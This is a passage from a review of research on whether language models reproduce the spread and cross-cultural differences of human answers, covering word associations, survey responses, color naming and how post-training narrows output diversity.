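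For these figures, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities for the valid answers to each question so that they added up to one. Before this rescaling, base models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers. They were closer to people in how they divided probability among those answers, but in actual use they would often have produced something else.

### Sampling a distribution and describing it

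In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a target distribution and checked whether repeated calls followed it. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction but giving only the more common answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

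Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some targets, GPT-4o's top answer was over a million times as likely as its second (a gap of more than 14 nats). Getting a 70–30 split between them would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

To test whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on five targets. The average total variation distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. They also tracked OLMo-2 through its development, and its distance rose from 0.236 as a base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

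The targets were a fair coin, a 70–30 split, five equally likely answers and two uneven distributions over five answers. For comparison, a model that ignored the instructions and gave every answer equally often would have an average distance of 0.18, and one that always gave the most common answer would average 0.54.

Overall, the base models did slightly worse than random guessing, with distances of 0.19 to 0.24 from the targets, and post-trained Qwen was as far off as a model that always gives the same answer. Base Llama, Mistral and Qwen did beat random guessing on the 70–30 split, with distances of 0.03 to 0.15 compared with 0.20 for guessing, so they were following the instructions to some extent. But much of the base models' advantage over post-trained models on this test comes from being noisier.

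Two checks support the view that instruction tuning, rather than further training in general, causes the change. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more training on text and code but no instruction tuning, was slightly closer to the targets than the original base model (a distance of 0.168 against 0.203). Jang and colleagues also took the difference between OLMo-2's weights before and after instruction tuning and added varying amounts of it to the base model. Adding all of it raised the distance from 0.236 to 0.317, and adding 125% raised it to 0.410. However, each stage builds on the previous one, so the results for the four stages do not isolate the separate effects of preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

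Post-trained models were much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. GPT-4o's average distance from the stated targets was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed probabilities or examples in a single reply. The prompt already contained the proportions, so the model mostly had to repeat them in the single reply, which makes the contrast less impressive.

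A test with survey questions is more convincing because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions that an American polling organization had put to the public. When the model answered as 100 different personas, its results had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. Using the demographic details of people who had answered each question did not improve the personas' results. In repeated trials, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

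GPT-4o thus contains information about how Americans' opinions vary that its individual answers do not reflect. The same may be true of word associations. If so, a model could estimate that about half of people respond to *beach* with *sand* and still answer *sand* every time.

Jang and colleagues brought out some of this hidden variety by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, raising the correlation from 0.57 to 0.68. Unlike the scrambled sentences in the color experiment, these changes made the answers both more varied and more like people's. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect on the variety of answers.

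### The One-Word Census

Many of these experiments used small or old models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had to answer 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", with one word, and almost always received each request eight times. *Oak* made up 95% of all answers to the tree request, and *hammer* made up 95% of answers to the request for a tool. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered *serendipity* 46% of the time.

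Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them, and the most common answer made up 69% of responses on average for models, compared with 36% for people. Only 31% of people named *oak* first when listing trees. Models also rarely gave some of the answers that were second most common among people. *Orange* was the first fruit named by 14% of people but made up only three of the models' 828 answers.

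These figures pool all the models and count each model several times but each person only once. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model in the 14 categories that had complete human data. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The models' votes were as varied as if they were split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one person had also given.

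The human data are category norms, for which participants listed as many members of a named category as they could. Parikh used the first item on each list. In free association, *tree* could also bring to mind *leaf*, *green* or *climb*, which are not kinds of tree. The participants were American undergraduates from around 2004, who are probably more alike than people in general, so the gap between models and people would likely be larger with a broader sample.

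One of the two exceptions shows how much a match can depend on the sample. When asked to name a country, 66% of the student participants named the United States, where they lived. The models named it in two of 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The models' answers varied more than the students' only because the students had an obvious answer that models lack. People from many countries would also have given more varied answers than the students did.

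The census also suggests that post-training reduces variety more in some models than in others. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among those of all the other models. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but on average V3.2's answers were about a third as likely among the other models' answers as V3-0324's. V3.2 came out later and had more training, so additional training can make a model less conventional. The gap was much smaller at a temperature of zero, which suggests that the two models have similar top answers and differ mostly in how widely their answers vary around them.

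### Which stage narrows the answers

Parikh also tested models whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, produced the largest change in every case. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, entropy fell from 3.19 to 1.35 bits at that stage, and later stages lowered it by only another 0.26 bits.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that where diversity collapses depends on the training data. They tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming and story writing, and measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned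 Think model and learned from a wider range of sources.

| Model and measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, distance from stated targets (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B, entropy in bits (Parikh) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
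| Olmo 3 Think, diversity as share of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, diversity as share of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Preference tuning reduced diversity by 23 percentage points in the Instruct version but only slightly in the Think version, which had little diversity left, so the two ended up with similar diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 in which reinforcement learning was the only post-training, and these kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make answers uniform, at least when it rewards success on checkable tasks rather than what raters prefer.

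Much of the narrowing happens before a model is trained on any preference data, so it can be only partly explained by the usual account, that preference tuning rewards a model for always giving the most popular answer. One possible reason is that instruction data often come from a few other models, whose answers are already uniform. OLMo's base model never answered *serendipity* when Parikh asked it 199 times to pick a word, but the instruction-tuned model gave that answer 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples. In some of these, it is the output of a made-up tool for choosing random words.

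Another explanation is that the base model already has favorite answers, and instruction tuning makes it give them consistently. Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers per category. The answer that the 105 models gave most often was already the base model's favorite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Instruction tuning did not increase that share. In the larger OLMo model, it mainly raised the probability of the top answer.

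Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this explanation with metaphors. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand instruction examples, none of which contained a metaphor about time. The trained model tended to call time a river. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich and retrained the model, it still preferred *river*, using it in 48% of its metaphors, and did not pick up *sandwich*. Changing the model's answers took five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor, but one example was enough to strengthen a comparison it already favored.

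Fortier and colleagues even made the base model's answers more uniform without any training. With a plain prompt, the model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. The effect was weaker for other subjects. For *hope*, the most common image was light, which appeared in 33% of the metaphors. Fortier and colleagues think that some base models may have seen many assistant-style replies in their original training data. If so, a recent base model has learned partly from other chatbots and doesn't reflect only human writing.

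*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested language models on random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, and introduced each task in 100 ways, some playful and some formal. The numbers that base models picked most often varied greatly with the introduction. After instruction tuning, all 100 introductions led to nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for a particular introduction. Preference tuning then concentrated the answers further on that distribution's most common numbers.

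These experiments suggest that instruction tuning usually selects from answers the base model already favors, and that preference tuning may narrow the selection further. The effect of each stage varies with the training data. None of the experiments used free association, and the tests on metaphors and random numbers provide little evidence about which of a base model's many distributions is closest to people's.

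### Closer to people, or only noisier?

Base models match the distribution of human answers more closely than post-trained models do on survey questions with a few fixed options. This could be a trivial result, because even choosing evenly among the options can match people better than always picking the same one. The closer match therefore does not show that a base model has learned which answers are common.

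Other results from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues are stronger evidence that it has. They gave models several answers from the same source, often a single person, and asked them to predict the next one. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. The researchers scored only each model's most probable answer, so a base model could not gain from random variation. Post-training more often helped than hurt on tests of general ability, so the post-trained models were probably not just worse at learning from examples. They seem to have had more trouble adjusting to a particular person.

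Noise is a much bigger problem with open-ended answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues set 22 tasks that each had many valid answers and used a program to check the responses. Without examples to follow, base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time. Their valid answers were varied, but counting the invalid ones too would greatly overstate the variety. Some of the diversity that post-training removes consists of such invalid answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the lost diversity was among correct programs, and the rest was among incorrect ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss was among correct answers.

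Word associations have no correct answers, but a fall in entropy can still make a model either less like people, if it loses *wave* as a response to *beach*, or more like them, if it loses a fragment of computer code.

*The Grounding Gap* describes a task closer to free association, in which people and models listed properties or situations that abstract words such as *justice* brought to mind. Models gave more purely verbal associations than people did and fewer connected with emotions. The distribution of these kinds of property over words never correlated above 0.38 between models and people, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Differences in instruction tuning did not explain the gap, so using a base model would not be enough to make the answers match people's.

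Base models therefore match people more closely when the options are fixed, and not only because their answers are noisier. The evidence on free association is inconclusive. A base model may well give *sand*, *sun* and *wave* in more humanlike proportions than its post-trained version, but it will also produce more words that nobody would say.

A researcher could test whether a base model resembles people more than its post-trained versions do only because its answers are more varied. The researcher would give all the models the same cues and set each model's temperature so that their answers had equal entropy. If the base model's answers were still more typical of people, extra variety could not explain its advantage. The researcher would also have to report how many answers were invalid and try several prompts, since a base model's distribution depends so much on the wording. Picking the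 best-fitting prompt would be a form of tuning to the norms, so the researcher should choose it on some cues and test it on others.

Examples in the prompt would reduce invalid answers but could also influence the valid ones. When Fortier and colleagues used nature metaphors as examples, the base model's metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog.

### Training a model to keep the spread

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also developed Spectrum Tuning, a kind of post-training meant to preserve variety. They drew on over 40 sources to assemble more than 90 tasks with many possible answers, such as opinion surveys, individual preferences and random draws. The method gives a base model a description of a task followed by many answers in random order, and trains it to predict each answer. The description does not count towards the loss.

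The model predicts the first answer from the description alone. The loss is cross-entropy, as in base-model training, so the model minimizes it by giving each answer a probability equal to that answer's share in the data. For later answers, the model can also use the earlier ones to infer what this person or process tends to produce.

On the seven datasets, none of which Sorensen, Newman and colleagues had used in training, the new models were closer to the target than base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equal in 10 and further away in one. They also gave over 90% of their probability to valid answers, compared with about half for base models. On the 22 open-ended tasks, the Gemma version, given no examples, produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts. The base model and the usual post-trained version each averaged 6.2 or fewer. Since only valid answers were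 counted, the improvement over the base model did not come from added noise.

These models generally do worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard tests of ability, and about as well as base models. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving the single best reply and for representing a range of answers.

They also started the extra training from post-trained models instead of base models. The average divergence from the target fell to 0.069 from either starting point, down from 0.228 for the post-trained models and 0.083 for the base models. Since the test datasets were new to the models, the extra training could not have taught them the answers directly. Ordinary post-training seems to preserve much of what a model has learned about people's variety, even though it no longer shows in the answers. De Deyne and colleagues' result for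 word associations fits this, because the Llama model they trained to match human responses to new cues had also started as an instruction-tuned assistant.

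## Whether models reproduce differences between cultures

A model can give varied answers but give the same range of answers for every country. Steerable pluralism requires its answers to differ between groups as people's answers do. Dai and colleagues ran the main test of this with word associations and found that models leaned towards American associations. Part of that result may come from the norms, because the groups compared differ in sample size and language.

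### Four groups and 881 cues

Dai and colleagues used 881 cues shared by the English and Mandarin Small World of Words norms and divided the responses into groups from the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania and China. They tested base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by comparing each model's associations for a cue with each group's ranked list.

They scored the models with position-weighted recall. Recall is the share of people's words that also appear in the model's list, and the weighting gives more credit for some positions than others. In a simple version, words near the top of people's list count most:

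recall = Σ_r w(r) · m(r) ÷ Σ_r w(r)

Here r is a word's rank among people's answers, w(r) is a weight that shrinks further down the list, and m(r) is 1 if the model lists the word and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a model that lists people's first and third words but not the second scores 1.33 ÷ 1.83, or about 0.73.

A score based on ranks can't test whether frequencies match. Suppose 60% of Americans give the most common answer to a cue, 10% the second and 5% the third, while in Britain the same three words get 20%, 19% and 18%. The ranked lists are identical, so any model gets the same score for both countries. The test can show whether a model can predict which words a group tends to give, which is only part of what distributional pluralism requires.

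The models fitted American associations better than British ones, and British ones better than those from Oceania. Dai and colleagues conclude that current models have a significant bias towards Western, especially American, associations.

CultureSteer changes a model's internal representations to bring its associations closer to a chosen culture's. Its developers consider prompts that merely name a culture superficial. The method substantially improved the fit across cultures. But it learns from the norms, so its success shows that a model can acquire a culture's associations through training, not that the original model had them.

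### How sample size can change the order

For each cue, the norms include about 59 Americans, 37 Chinese participants, nine Britons and eight people from Oceania. Among the English-speaking groups, those the models fit better also have larger samples.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all three English-speaking groups have the same associations with a cue. Ten common words each come to mind for 20% of people, and 50 rarer words each come to mind for 2%, which makes three responses per person on average. A model lists the ten common words, so its list includes all of every group's main associations.

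If a researcher keeps each group's ten most frequent answers, the list from 59 Americans will contain almost all of the common words. Lists from groups of eight or nine people will contain only six or seven of them on average, and the rest will be rarer words that one or two people happened to give. The model would therefore appear to match Americans best even if the groups did not differ at all.

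Keeping every answer can reverse the order of the groups. Fifty-nine people would give about 45 different words, and the model's ten words would cover 22% of them. Eight people would give about 16 different words, and the model would cover 53% of them. These figures weight every word equally, and giving the top words more weight would raise the American score. Where a researcher cuts off the lists can therefore decide which group a model seems to fit best.

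A fairer comparison would draw eight people at random from each group, build the lists from their answers, score the model and repeat this many times. If the American advantage remained, sample size could not explain it. Without this control, the order of the three English-speaking groups is weak evidence of American bias.

Language might explain a Western advantage over China, because cues and responses often have no exact translation. Sample size does not easily explain it, because the Chinese lists draw on responses from about four times as many people per cue as the British ones.

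Tokenization could also contribute. If a researcher reads a model's most probable next tokens, a word stored as one token has an advantage over one split into several. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that the way models divide Arabic text into tokens contributes to what looks like cultural bias, and that larger Arabic vocabularies made the problem worse. Arabic and Chinese have very different writing systems, so this finding doesn't show that the problem occurs in Mandarin, but it is a reason to check.

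### Two models on the same norms

Comparing two models on the same norms avoids many of these difficulties. Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on American associations with English prompts and on Chinese associations with Chinese prompts. They measured how much each model's top five words overlapped with people's.

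On the American norms, Llama scored 0.754 and Qwen 0.633. On the Chinese norms, Qwen scored higher, with 0.481 to Llama's 0.260. A small sample or an awkward list would have lowered both models' scores, so neither can easily explain the reversal, which suggests a difference between the models themselves.

However, the two models may differ more in language ability than in cultural knowledge. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and is better at Chinese, and Liu and colleagues always changed the language together with the culture. Asking both models in English about Chinese people's associations would help separate language ability from cultural knowledge.

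Both models scored higher on American associations than on Chinese ones, which looks like the bias that Dai and colleagues reported. But part of the gap remained after Liu and colleagues trained the models on each country's norms. After training on Mandarin associations, both models reached 0.689 on new cues, even though they had started far apart. After training on American associations, Llama reached 0.875 and Qwen 0.761. Chinese responses may be harder to predict or to match word for word, in which case the original gap overstates the models' bias toward American associations.

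Some errors were the same in both languages. The models' associations were more abstract than people's, by about 0.27 on a five-point scale for English and 0.28 for Chinese. For *emotions*, people gave *feelings* but also concrete words such as *tears*, while models mostly gave words such as *empathy* and *love*. Training closed more than half of this gap. A researcher who looked only at Chinese data might mistake the abstractness for a failure to understand Chinese culture, but the models made the same error about Americans.

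The models also had difficulty estimating how common each association was. In another task, Liu and colleagues gave them a cue and a randomly ordered list of people's associations with it, and asked them to rank the words by how often people gave them. The correlation with the true order was only 0.21 to 0.29 before training and 0.23 to 0.32 afterwards. So a model can produce many of the right words and still rank them poorly by frequency.

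Color terms are among the cues for which culture seems to matter most. In Liu and colleagues' examples, Americans respond to *red* with *danger*, *stop* or *anger*, and Chinese participants respond with *happiness*, *celebration* or *luck*. *Green* can lead to *envy* in the United States and to *hat* in China, where a man who "wears a green hat" has an unfaithful partner. A cultural difference in color associations can therefore come from an idiom, and a model could reproduce it without knowing how people feel about the color.

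### Whether learning associations changes expressed values

Dai and colleagues also tested CultureSteer on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, family and other subjects. The method brought a model's answers closer to those of the target culture in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the model's answers fitted American values less well after it learned American associations. The researchers report that the method also helped on other tasks that depend on culture, including a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

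Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They trained some copies of each model to generate people's associations and used reinforcement learning to train other copies to rank them. They then asked the models 221 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the probabilities the models gave to the options with the answers of American or Chinese respondents. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, where a lower distance means a closer match.

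| Norms and survey | Model | Trained to | Change in association score | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Llama | generate | +0.121 | 0.324 | 0.392 |
| United States | Llama | rank | +0.029 | 0.324 | 0.288 |
| United States | Qwen | generate | +0.128 | 0.388 | 0.355 |
| United States | Qwen | rank | +0.029 | 0.388 | 0.353 |
| China | Llama | generate | +0.429 | 0.459 | 0.421 |
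| China | Llama | rank | +0.015 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| China | Qwen | generate | +0.208 | 0.415 | 0.325 |
| China | Qwen | rank | +0.032 | 0.415 | 0.374 |

The association score for models trained to generate words is their overlap with people's top five words, while the score for models trained to rank words is the correlation with people's ranking. Gains are therefore comparable only between models trained the same way.

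Seven of the eight distances fell, all significantly. But the models that learned the most about a culture's associations did not improve most on its values, as they should have if learning the associations had caused the improvement. Among the models trained to rank, Llama's ranking of Chinese associations improved least (by 0.015), but its fit to Chinese values improved by far the most. Among those trained to generate, Llama gained twice as much as Qwen on Chinese associations but less than half as much on values.

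Another possible explanation is that training made the models' answers less extreme. On whether heaven exists, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 97% before it was trained to generate Chinese associations and 85% afterwards. This brought it slightly closer to Chinese respondents, 12% of whom said yes, but also closer to Americans, 65% of whom said yes. The same is true of all five questions that Liu and colleagues print as examples. Less extreme answers could bring a model closer to almost any population even if it had learned nothing about culture.

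Qwen's answers are more convincing. When asked whether freedom or equality matters more, its probability of choosing freedom fell from 83% to 33%. Among survey respondents, 77% of Americans and 34% of Chinese chose freedom. On the question about heaven, Qwen's probability fell from 71% to 18%. Both probabilities fell well below the American figures and ended close to the Chinese ones, although the researchers chose the five questions to illustrate shifts of this kind.

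Liu and colleagues also looked at the 50 questions on which American and Chinese respondents differed most. Qwen's answers were closer to the Chinese ones on 13 of these questions before training and on 25 afterwards. Llama's count rose from 20 to 24. Qwen's increase is substantial, but a model that leaned towards neither country would also be expected to score 25 out of 50.

To test how much the content of the associations matters, a researcher could train another copy of the model on the same Chinese responses after shuffling them among the cues, so that *red* might be paired with *fish*. The training data would keep the same language, format and vocabulary but have no meaningful associations. If this copy also moved closer to Chinese values, the associations would not be the reason for the shift.

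Steering a model towards a culture may also make its answers less varied than those of people within that culture. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found a trade-off between how accurately a model's answers fit a place and how diverse they are. They also found that adjustments to a model's internal activity which made its answers more local carried over to other languages and tasks. A model can therefore contain local knowledge that its ordinary answers don't show, but bringing that knowledge out may make it answer like one typical Chinese person instead of a varied population, which recall scores would reward.

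### Naming colors in different languages

Color naming is a simpler test of cultural difference than color association because everyone sees the same color and only has to name it. Languages divide colors differently. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*).

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether models follow such divisions. They asked 103 British and 51 Russian participants to choose from 15 names for each of 330 color samples. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same choices ten times per color, with each color written as a code. For each group, the researchers mapped the most common name for every color. They compared the maps using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two maps group the colors identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

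GPT-4's maps matched people's best, with an index of 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, compared with 0.39 and 0.35 for GPT-3. Two groups of English speakers, one tested online and one in a laboratory, were clearly more like each other than GPT-4 was like them, with an index of about 0.73 to 0.75.

In Russian, GPT-4 used both words for blue. It chose *siniy* most often for 18 colors and *goluboy* for 33, while people chose *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-4's total number of blues was close to people's (51 compared with 55), but it put the boundary between the two words in a different place. The list of names already contained both words, so the experiment tests where GPT-4 draws the line, not whether it would make the distinction unprompted.

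In *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) removed the list and extended the test to 22 languages. They wanted to know whether the internet and international trade had made color vocabularies alike, and used GPT-4 as an extreme case of a globalized speaker because it was trained on text in all of these languages. Each of the 2,280 participants had grown up with a single language and named 50 of the 330 colors.

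Their color maps were more alike than those from an older survey of 110 unwritten languages, with an average similarity index between groups of 0.64 compared with 0.43. But the maps still differed, with the English map scoring 0.70 against the Dutch one, 0.55 against the Russian one and 0.42 against the Japanese one.

GPT-4 reproduced some of the differences between languages in how people name colors. Vietnamese uses *xanh* for both green and blue, and it was the most common name for 148 colors among people and for 140 in GPT-4's responses. Across languages, the number of color terms people used correlated modestly (0.39) with the number GPT-4 used, but with so few languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7.

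GPT-4 also made a similar mistake in different languages. It used more color terms than people did, many of them rare, such as *burgundy* and *maroon* in English. In German, its most frequent choice was *türkis* (turquoise), which was its top name for 55 of the 330 colors but was not German participants' top name for any color. GPT-4 also overused *turquoise* in English, so the error is probably not specific to German.

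GPT-4 gave fewer distinct names for the same color than people did, even though Niedermann and colleagues asked it 50 times per color and had only about 13 human answers. The gap would have been larger with equal numbers of answers. GPT-4 therefore varied between languages but lost much of the variation among speakers of one language. The correlation for the number of terms would not show this loss, because a model can use many terms overall and still use only one for each color.

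Some differences in a model's responses across languages have nothing to do with culture. Gomez-Villa and colleagues extended their English-language study of image-accepting models to nine other languages and listed the color terms that every model used in each language. They attribute the differences between the lists mostly to uneven training data. Adding a model that was weak in a language shortened that language's list, regardless of which color terms its speakers use.

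Newer models may do better. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash aligned well with English speakers. That experiment was in English, so it did not test whether Gemini reproduces differences between languages.

### Colors and emotions inside multilingual models

Two studies from late 2026 examined how models represent words internally rather than how they answer. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents a word as a long list of numbers. Researchers can measure which words have similar lists and compare those similarities across languages.

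Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used people's descriptions of colors to compare how six models arrange colors in up to ten languages. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, pairs of languages scored between 0.15 and 0.7, depending on the layer and model. Agreement was highest in the early layers and fell towards the output. The models' arrangements matched the way people see color much less well, at 0 to 0.2.

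Models therefore seem to start from a partly shared color vocabulary and treat languages more separately as they approach an answer. That would allow cultural differences to appear in the answers, but the measure cannot show whether these differences match those between human speakers. A model that distorted Portuguese at random would also have low agreement between Portuguese and English. The data are also very uneven, as one of the two sets has 4,677 descriptions in English and 164 in Portuguese.

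There is some evidence that models reproduce cultural differences in how emotion words are related. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) studied 200 emotion terms in each of four languages, using models from Alibaba, Mistral AI and Google. They compared the models with earlier maps for different language families, which link emotion concepts that share a word. In all three models, the fit to the Indo-European map, relative to the fit to the Chinese family's map, was better for English, French and Spanish than for Mandarin. Because Mandarin was the only language from the Chinese family, this could partly reflect something specific to Mandarin text.

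Frustration is one example. Psychologists have found that English speakers treat it as close to anger, while French and Spanish speakers connect it more with sadness and powerlessness. In all three models, *angry* was among the five terms nearest to *frustrated*. The nearest Spanish terms included *desanimado* (discouraged) and *angustiado* (distressed). The French results were less clear, because *furieux* (furious) was among the nearest five in every model.

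Ries and colleagues also found signs of a bias toward English. They used a model's internal representations to predict how pleasant French and Spanish words are. The representations predicted ratings of the words' English translations better than native speakers' ratings of the words themselves. The models may have learned English speakers' feelings about these words, though English ratings could also be easier to predict if they contain less noise.

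Color-emotion surveys use emotion words as answer options. If a model represents *frustration* and its translation differently, its color associations can change with the language even when it represents the color the same way.

### A test against the 30-nation survey

No published study appears to have tested a language model against the 30-nation color-emotion survey. The closest studies each compare models with people from a single country. Fukushima and colleagues used people in Japan, and Mukherjee and colleagues used American students. *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* measures the colors in images that models generate for different emotions, which is a different task from the one in the survey.

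The survey would nevertheless suit such a test well, and translations of its questions already exist. A model could answer as each of the 4,598 participants, with that person's nation, age and gender in the prompt. Asking about all 12 colors in one conversation would match the survey's design and allow comparisons between simulated individuals.

Researchers should vary nationality and language separately. They could prompt a model to answer as a Finn in Finnish, as a Finn in English, and in Finnish with no stated nationality. If the model's associations depended only on the language of the prompt, it would miss differences between nations that took the survey in the same language, such as those between New Zealanders' and Nigerians' answers about blue and sadness.

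Naming a group in the prompt may not be enough to change a model's answers. In *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?*, Cınar, Robinson and Gedik (2026) asked GPT-5 to list animals, fruits and household objects aloud, with one minute for each. In a pilot, telling it to answer as an illiterate Turkish adult made no meaningful difference. Given the profiles of literate adults, it named 149 items on average, while the real literate participants named 63 and the illiterate ones 39. A color test should also check that the persona changes the model's answers before measuring how accurate the change is.

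The main score should be the correlation between the model's and people's differences from the worldwide average for each nation, so that a model that always returns the average earns no credit. A useful second baseline predicts each nation's differences using those of nations that are nearby or speak related languages, since such nations have somewhat similar associations. A model that did no better than this baseline would have shown only that it can reproduce roughly which countries are alike.

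A correlation doesn't show whether a model exaggerates. For nation n, a researcher can measure this with a slope:

b_n = Σ k_n(c, e) · d_n(c, e) ÷ Σ d_n(c, e)²

As before, d is the human difference and k is the model's difference for a color c and emotion e, and the sums cover all 240 pairs. A slope above 1 suggests exaggeration, and a slope near zero means the model barely distinguishes the nation from others. Chinese participants connected white with sadness 17 percentage points more often than people elsewhere. If a model made the connection 90% of the time when answering as a Chinese person and 13% of the time otherwise, its difference would be 77 points, about four and a half times too large. Exaggerating every difference by the same factor would not lower the correlation.

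Sampling noise lowers the slope. It accounts for about 38% of the squared differences in the Israeli data, so even a perfect model would have a slope of only about 0.62 there. A researcher would have to divide the measured slope by that figure, or estimate the correction by splitting the participants into halves.

The program that guessed people's nations from their answers was right for 34% of real participants, and it could also be used to check simulated individuals. A researcher could train it on real people's answers and then apply it to the simulated ones. If it guessed the right nation for about a third of the simulated people, their nations would be about as recognizable as those of real people. A rate of 90% would suggest stereotyping, even if each nation's averages looked reasonable.

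Memorization is harder to rule out. The survey's data have been public since 2020, and a model's training data may include articles about the results that link white or purple to mourning customs. The safest test would use new answers from countries that the project has not yet covered, collected after the model's training ended so that it could not have learned them in advance.

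## What a match with the norms would show about pluralism

A model that gave each association as often as people in a given country do, for every country, would be pluralistic about word association. Whether it would also reflect how people's values differ depends on how much an association reveals about the person who makes it.

### The case for reading values from associations

In *Subjective Meaning and Culture*, Szalay and Deese (1978) used word associations to compare groups' shared perceptions, attitudes and cultural frames of reference. They studied what a word means to the people who use it, which they called "subjective meaning".

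Szalay and Bryson (1977), in *Filipinos in the Navy*, applied this kind of method to Filipino and American servicemen. Participants gave a series of responses to each cue, and earlier responses scored more points. They illustrate the method by comparing Korean, Colombian and American responses to *hungry*. *Rice* earned 161 of the Korean group's 250 points for foods, but only 13 of the American group's 327. *Poor*, *beggar* and similar words scored 193 points among Koreans, 175 among Colombians and 76 among Americans. Szalay and Bryson argue that because associations with concrete words like *hungry* fit what is known about each culture, researchers can also accept the results for abstract words like *socialism*. That is a large inference, because the *rice* responses show what Koreans eat but little about what they value.

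They measured attitudes more directly by having two judges sort the responses into positive, negative and neutral:

attitude index = 100 × (points for positive responses − points for negative responses) ÷ points for all responses

The judges' sorting agreed closely in earlier experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. In a separate report, *Measurement of Ethnic-Racial and Cultural Perceptions and Attitudes through Word Associations*, Szalay and Bryson describe the method as validated, with results comparable to most of the measures they checked it against.

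Political groups differ in their associations too. *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* (van Loon, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2024) cites earlier evidence that Democrats and Republicans interpret poverty differently, and suggests that a conservative might connect freedom with economic independence while a liberal might connect it with civil liberties. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo* compares the moral words selected by 131 liberals and 52 conservatives in the United States. The two groups favored different kinds of moral concern, but the effect was modest. Choosing moral words from a list is also much closer to stating one's values than free association is.

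### Why one answer can express opposite values

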